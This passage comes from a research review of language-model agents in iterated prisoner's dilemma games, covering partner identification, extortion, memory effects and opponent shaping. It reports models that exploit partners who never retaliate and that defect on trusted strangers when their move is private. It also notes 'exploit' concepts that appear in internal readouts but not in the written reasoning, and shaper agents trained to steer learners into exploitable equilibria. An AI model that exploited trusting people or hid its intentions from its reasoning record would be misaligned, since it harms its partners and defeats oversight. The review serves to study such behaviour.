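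Cooperation also depends on whom the agents meet in training. In both studies, removing the simpler partners led to defection, so an agent trained only against copies of itself might learn to defect. Weis and colleagues split the games evenly between learning agents and memory-one players. We don't yet know what share of each the agents need, or what would happen if the simpler partners were less varied than random memory-one strategies, or if most of them couldn't be induced to cooperate.

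The hardest test would be to freeze a finished cooperator from the mixed pool, train a new agent against it for a long time, and see whether the new agent can average more than 1 a round while holding the cooperator below 1. Weis and colleagues trained an exploiter against the agent from their first step, which had played only against memory-one players.

A fully trained cooperator could plausibly resist extortion or give in to it. It spent half its training with learners that were trying to extort it, so it may have learned to refuse bad terms. But it spent the other half finding the best response to fixed memory-one players, which is what made the first agent exploitable. An extortioner that never changes its strategy is a fixed memory-one player, and if it is treated as one, the cooperator's best response is to give in.

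LOLA agents also cooperated with each other, but they ran into trouble against an opponent that optimised for longer than they had planned for. Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with equals but kept extorting more naive learners. An agent that cooperates with its training partners may still look like a naive learner, and so a target for extortion, to a newcomer that can plan further ahead.

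## How language-model agents treat cooperators they have identified

Weis and colleagues' agents were small networks trained only on the prisoner's dilemma. A large language model's training data includes much of what people have written about the game, and the model can work out in words what its partner is doing. Researchers usually put the payoffs and the moves so far into a text prompt and ask for the next move. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn about its partner only from the record in the prompt.

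### Reading a model's guess about its partner

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games, 50 against each of five fixed strategies. This reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The prompt gave payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, showed the last ten rounds, and put the chance of another round at 70%, though every game lasted 30 rounds. They asked the model for the action that best served its long-run interest, without naming the game or the possible strategies.

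To track the model's guess about its partner's strategy, Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the partner was using, and whether the model would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer.

In round 14 of one game with an always-cooperator, the model's guess about its partner's strategy swung back and forth as it reread the record. The guess settled when the model wrote that the partner had cooperated regardless of what the model did. The record could show this only because the model had already defected. Within about five more sentences, the probability of defecting jumped and stayed high until the end of the reasoning.

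The table gives averages over all rounds, before and after the model reasoned. The best reply is to cooperate with tit-for-tat and to defect against a partner that always cooperates, always defects or chooses by coin toss. Against grim trigger, the best reply is to cooperate until the first defection and defect afterwards.

| Partner | Correct identification | Probability of the best reply |
|---|---|---|
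| Always cooperate | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defect | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Coin-tosser | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

This model exploited always-cooperators more reliably as the probability it assigned to their strategy rose from 65% to 100%. Over the same period, its probability of defecting averaged 60% in the first ten rounds, 92% in the next ten and 98% in the last ten.

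It treated grim trigger much the same way, because the two strategies look identical until someone defects. By the last ten rounds, it defected on a grim-trigger partner 93% of the time, so cooperation had ended in nearly every game. The high score for grim trigger in the table mostly reflects defection after the punishment had begun. The early defections may have been reasonable. At a discount factor of 0.7, always defecting yields 16.7 against an always-cooperator and 7.3 against grim trigger, compared with 10 for cooperating. If the partner must be one of these two, always defecting has the higher expected payoff when the chance of an always-cooperator is above 29%.

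### Why the model misread tit-for-tat

When the model identified tit-for-tat correctly, it tended to cooperate. But it misidentified the strategy in almost half of the rounds, often as "always defect". The average probability it assigned to tit-for-tat fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

Further reasoning often made the model's identification worse. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended in a wrong identification, the model had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning. In one case, it had concluded that its partner was almost certainly playing tit-for-tat, but after rereading one of its own defections from round 3, it abandoned the idea within eight sentences.

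Some of these errors were unavoidable, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the visible record fits tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect equally well. The model could have learned more by cooperating once and then defecting while it waited to see the reaction. That plan is worth about 6.9 against tit-for-tat and 2.3 against a partner who will never cooperate again, compared with 3.3 for defecting throughout, so it is the better choice if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 22%. The model erred more by not testing its conclusion, when a test risked little, than by misreading the record.

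The 70% chance of another round also makes this a weak test of cooperation with tit-for-tat, because it is barely above the two-thirds threshold at which steady cooperation becomes better than defecting every other round. Steady cooperation has an expected total payoff of 10, compared with 9.8 for alternating.

### What the readout can show

The multiple-choice question listed strategies that the game prompt had left out, so it may have produced a more clearly defined belief than the one the model used to choose its move. The readout also seems to have been biased towards some answers. Before any reasoning, it almost never gave "always cooperate", even though partners using that strategy had cooperated on every recorded move.

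The timing suggests that the agent's guess about its partner's strategy influenced its move. With always-cooperators, the guess typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, while the choice of move settled at the end. Changes in the guess also predicted changes in the choice better than the reverse. To show that the guess caused the move, Tirapongprasert and colleagues would have had to alter the guess and see whether the move changed. They left that more direct intervention for future work, though they did remove individual sentences to measure the effect on later text.

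They also used the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a model's internal activity is likely to lead to. In 74% of rounds, words such as "exploit" and "exploitation" appeared in this readout but never in the written reasoning. These words were most common with partners that tossed a coin or always cooperated, and least common with partners that always defected, which offer nothing to exploit. But the words alone don't show whether the model was considering exploiting its partner or the risk of being exploited.

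### How much models differ

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. The table shows how often some of them cooperated overall, after a partner cooperated, and after a partner defected. The figures combine results from ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and from all the partners each model met.

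| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first five models all cooperate much more often after a partner cooperates than after it defects. GPT-5 Nano almost always defects. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates slightly more often after a defection, so a partner has nothing to gain by cooperating with it.

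Affonso likens the Claude models to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, because the Gemini 3 models forgive less than 3% of defections. But a low forgiveness rate doesn't distinguish the two strategies, since ordinary tit-for-tat doesn't forgive defections either. They differ in how they respond when a punished partner goes back to cooperating. To measure that difference, we would need separate figures for rounds after mutual cooperation and rounds after the model alone defected.

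Combining the games also makes the percentages harder to interpret. Some games have four players, so there is no single partner to reciprocate. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation payoff T is 7, so two players who take turns defecting earn more than two who always cooperate. The percentages are better evidence of a general tendency than of any exact strategy.

That tendency can change sharply between releases. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. If Ann trades through a software agent, what Ben has learned about it may no longer be true after she updates it.

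### Partners who never retaliate

A model with a tit-for-tat profile might still exploit a partner who never retaliates. Affonso reports that Anthropic's leading models cooperated 100% of the time with always-cooperators in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Each game lasted ten rounds, so they earned 30 points out of a possible 50. Models such as GPT-5 Nano cooperated little with any partner.

The 100% figure is based on very little play, because each leading model met each fixed strategy only once per game. It also doesn't show what these models would do with a partner they had identified. A model that never defects can't discover that its partner wouldn't retaliate. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' model became sure of its always-cooperators by defecting on them. The Claude models may have been unwilling to exploit such a partner, or they may never have tested whether it would retaliate.

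Behaviour in the last round is more informative, because the prompt gave the number of rounds and nobody can retaliate after the last one. Across the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 32%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. The best response to a tit-for-tat partner is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, so Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation looks self-interested.

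Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, though he acknowledges that they may just not apply backward induction. The second explanation is somewhat less likely, because defecting in the last round takes only the first step of backward induction. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would tell a model before the first round that its partner will cooperate whatever the model does, and then count the model's defections.

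### What the prompt asks for and what the model already knows

The two studies' results could differ because of their prompts as well as their models. Tirapongprasert and colleagues asked their model to serve its own long-run interest. Defecting against an always-cooperator is the best way to do that, so the result is better evidence of what the model can work out than of what it would do without that instruction. Affonso's sample prompt contains the rules, the record and a question, but no instruction to maximise the model's score. He planned to vary the stated goal and the cover story but didn't do so at scale. Neither study shows whether a model that doesn't exploit always-cooperators would start to if its user asked for the highest possible score.

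The models' training also covered the literature on these games. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' study, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that its partner was using tit-for-tat, although the prompt didn't mention the strategy. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but a model could still recognise the standard textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Success with a famous strategy is therefore weak evidence that a model could infer an unfamiliar one. Familiarity didn't guarantee success either, since the DeepSeek model cooperated with tit-for-tat only about a third of the time.

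These numbers also may not apply to current systems. The DeepSeek model has only 14 billion parameters, and developers have since released successors to the larger models in Affonso's comparison. Cooperation rates changed by tens of percentage points between earlier versions, so size and general ability are a poor guide to how the successors behave.

### Extortionate and generous partners

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters against the two extortionate and two generous programs that Hilbe and colleagues had used with students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. The prompt included the length of the game and an instruction to maximise the model's total score.

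The first column of figures shows how much more the model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones. The second shows how much less it cooperated after being cheated than after mutual cooperation. Both are in percentage points.

| Model | Extra cooperation with generous programs | Drop after being cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 | 47 |
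| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 | −28 |

The students cooperated 34 points more with the generous programs than with the extortioners, about the same difference as the DeepSeek model showed. Llama cooperated more with the extortioners, and more after being cheated, which benefits an extortioner. The first three models in the table are reasoning models, so training a model to reason doesn't by itself make it sensitive to its partner.

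Against the extortioners, the reasoning models' games ended up close to mutual defection, which was a poor way to maximise their score. Over 30 rounds against the strong extortioner, always cooperating earns about 55 points on average, while always defecting earns 30.

Hilbe and colleagues thought that students refused extortion to punish it, but Qwen's written reasoning points to a different cause. It assumed that the partner would cooperate with a fixed probability *p*. Cooperating would then earn 3*p* and defecting 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1, which is always larger, so Qwen defected. The calculation is right for a partner that cooperates at random with a fixed probability, but it ignores any effect of Qwen's move on the partner's next one. DOWNING started from the same assumption in Axelrod's first tournament. Apparent firmness towards an extortioner can therefore be a mistake that would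 also ruin cooperation with tit-for-tat.

When Jung and colleagues added a short reminder that the best move for one round might not give the highest total, Qwen's extra cooperation with generous programs rose from 53 to 80 points. Qwen kept cooperating with them throughout the game and still stopped cooperating with extortioners. The same measure hardly changed for Llama, moving from −12 to −10. Qwen evidently could respond to a reactive partner, but it didn't reliably do so without a reminder.

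In single-round games, the models saw a stranger's public score, which rose each time the stranger cooperated. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. When their own move was private, however, they sometimes defected more against strangers with the top score of 5 than against those with a 4. Jung and colleagues read this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when nobody will find out, though the drop in cooperation is small and occurs only at the top score.

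In the other test, five copies of a model played each other, and in some groups the prompt told two of them to be patient, forgiving cooperators. Compared with groups without such cooperators, the remaining three cooperated about 9 points more if they were reasoning models and about 10 points less if they were not.

### How much of the record a model sees

A longer record should help a model identify its partner, but it also preserves every past defection. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round. They tested seven models in four games and varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80.

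In the prisoner's dilemma, the seven models' cooperation rates ranged from 3% to 82% when they had no record of earlier rounds. Showing them just the previous round, which is all the history tit-for-tat requires, raised the rate to at least 99% for every model.

Cooperation declined as models saw more past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it declined for only two models. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 97% with two visible rounds to 85% with 80, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 92% to 36% with five visible rounds and to 21% with 80. The other five models stayed at about 100%. Declines were more common in the other games. In a trust game, for example, Gemma-3-12B's rate fell from 51% to 9.5%.

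Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the prompt or its contents had caused cooperation to fall. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so old defections had caused most of the decline. This fits the case in which the DeepSeek model gave up a correct identification after rereading an old defection. It also means anyone who can edit an agent's record of past dealings can change how it treats its partner.

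Models often cooperated less when they reasoned in writing before answering. In the game where reasoning lowered Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation most, with 80 rounds visible, the model cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first.

Forgetting can act like forgiveness, and it has a similar drawback. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw two rounds of history with a copy that saw 80, and the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more. With Llama-4-Scout, the gap was 28 points.

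Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from a public-goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation then rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Testing it against a copy of itself can't rule this out, because two players that always cooperate would also score 100%. We would have to see how the trained model responds to a partner who defects.

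### Training a model to shape its partner

All the models so far kept the same weights throughout a game. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) let both players learn by changing their weights. They used a training method they call ShapeLLM on gemma-2-2b-it, a small model with about 2 billion parameters.

1. A naive learner plays games of 20 rounds and sees only the outcome of the previous round. After each game, it updates its weights to raise its own payoff.
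2. The "shaper" plays five games in a row with the same learner. Its prompt includes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred across those games.
3. The shaper updates its own weights only after the fifth game, to raise its total payoff over all five. It can therefore profit from a move that costs it points now but changes what the learner does later.

Two naive learners ended up in mutual defection, each earning 1 per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it steered the other towards what Garcia Segura and colleagues call "exploitable equilibria". They report similar success in Matching Pennies and in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. They also used shaping to raise both players' payoffs in a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma and in Stag Hunt, where both do best by coordinating.

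These models answered with a single token and didn't reason in writing, so the experiment is closer to the earlier work with small networks than to a conversation between two capable agents. The experiment shows that a pretrained language model can learn to shape a partner when training rewards it. Weis and colleagues proposed that such models might draw each other into cooperation by adapting within a game. This experiment doesn't test their proposal, because the learner adapted by changing its weights between games.
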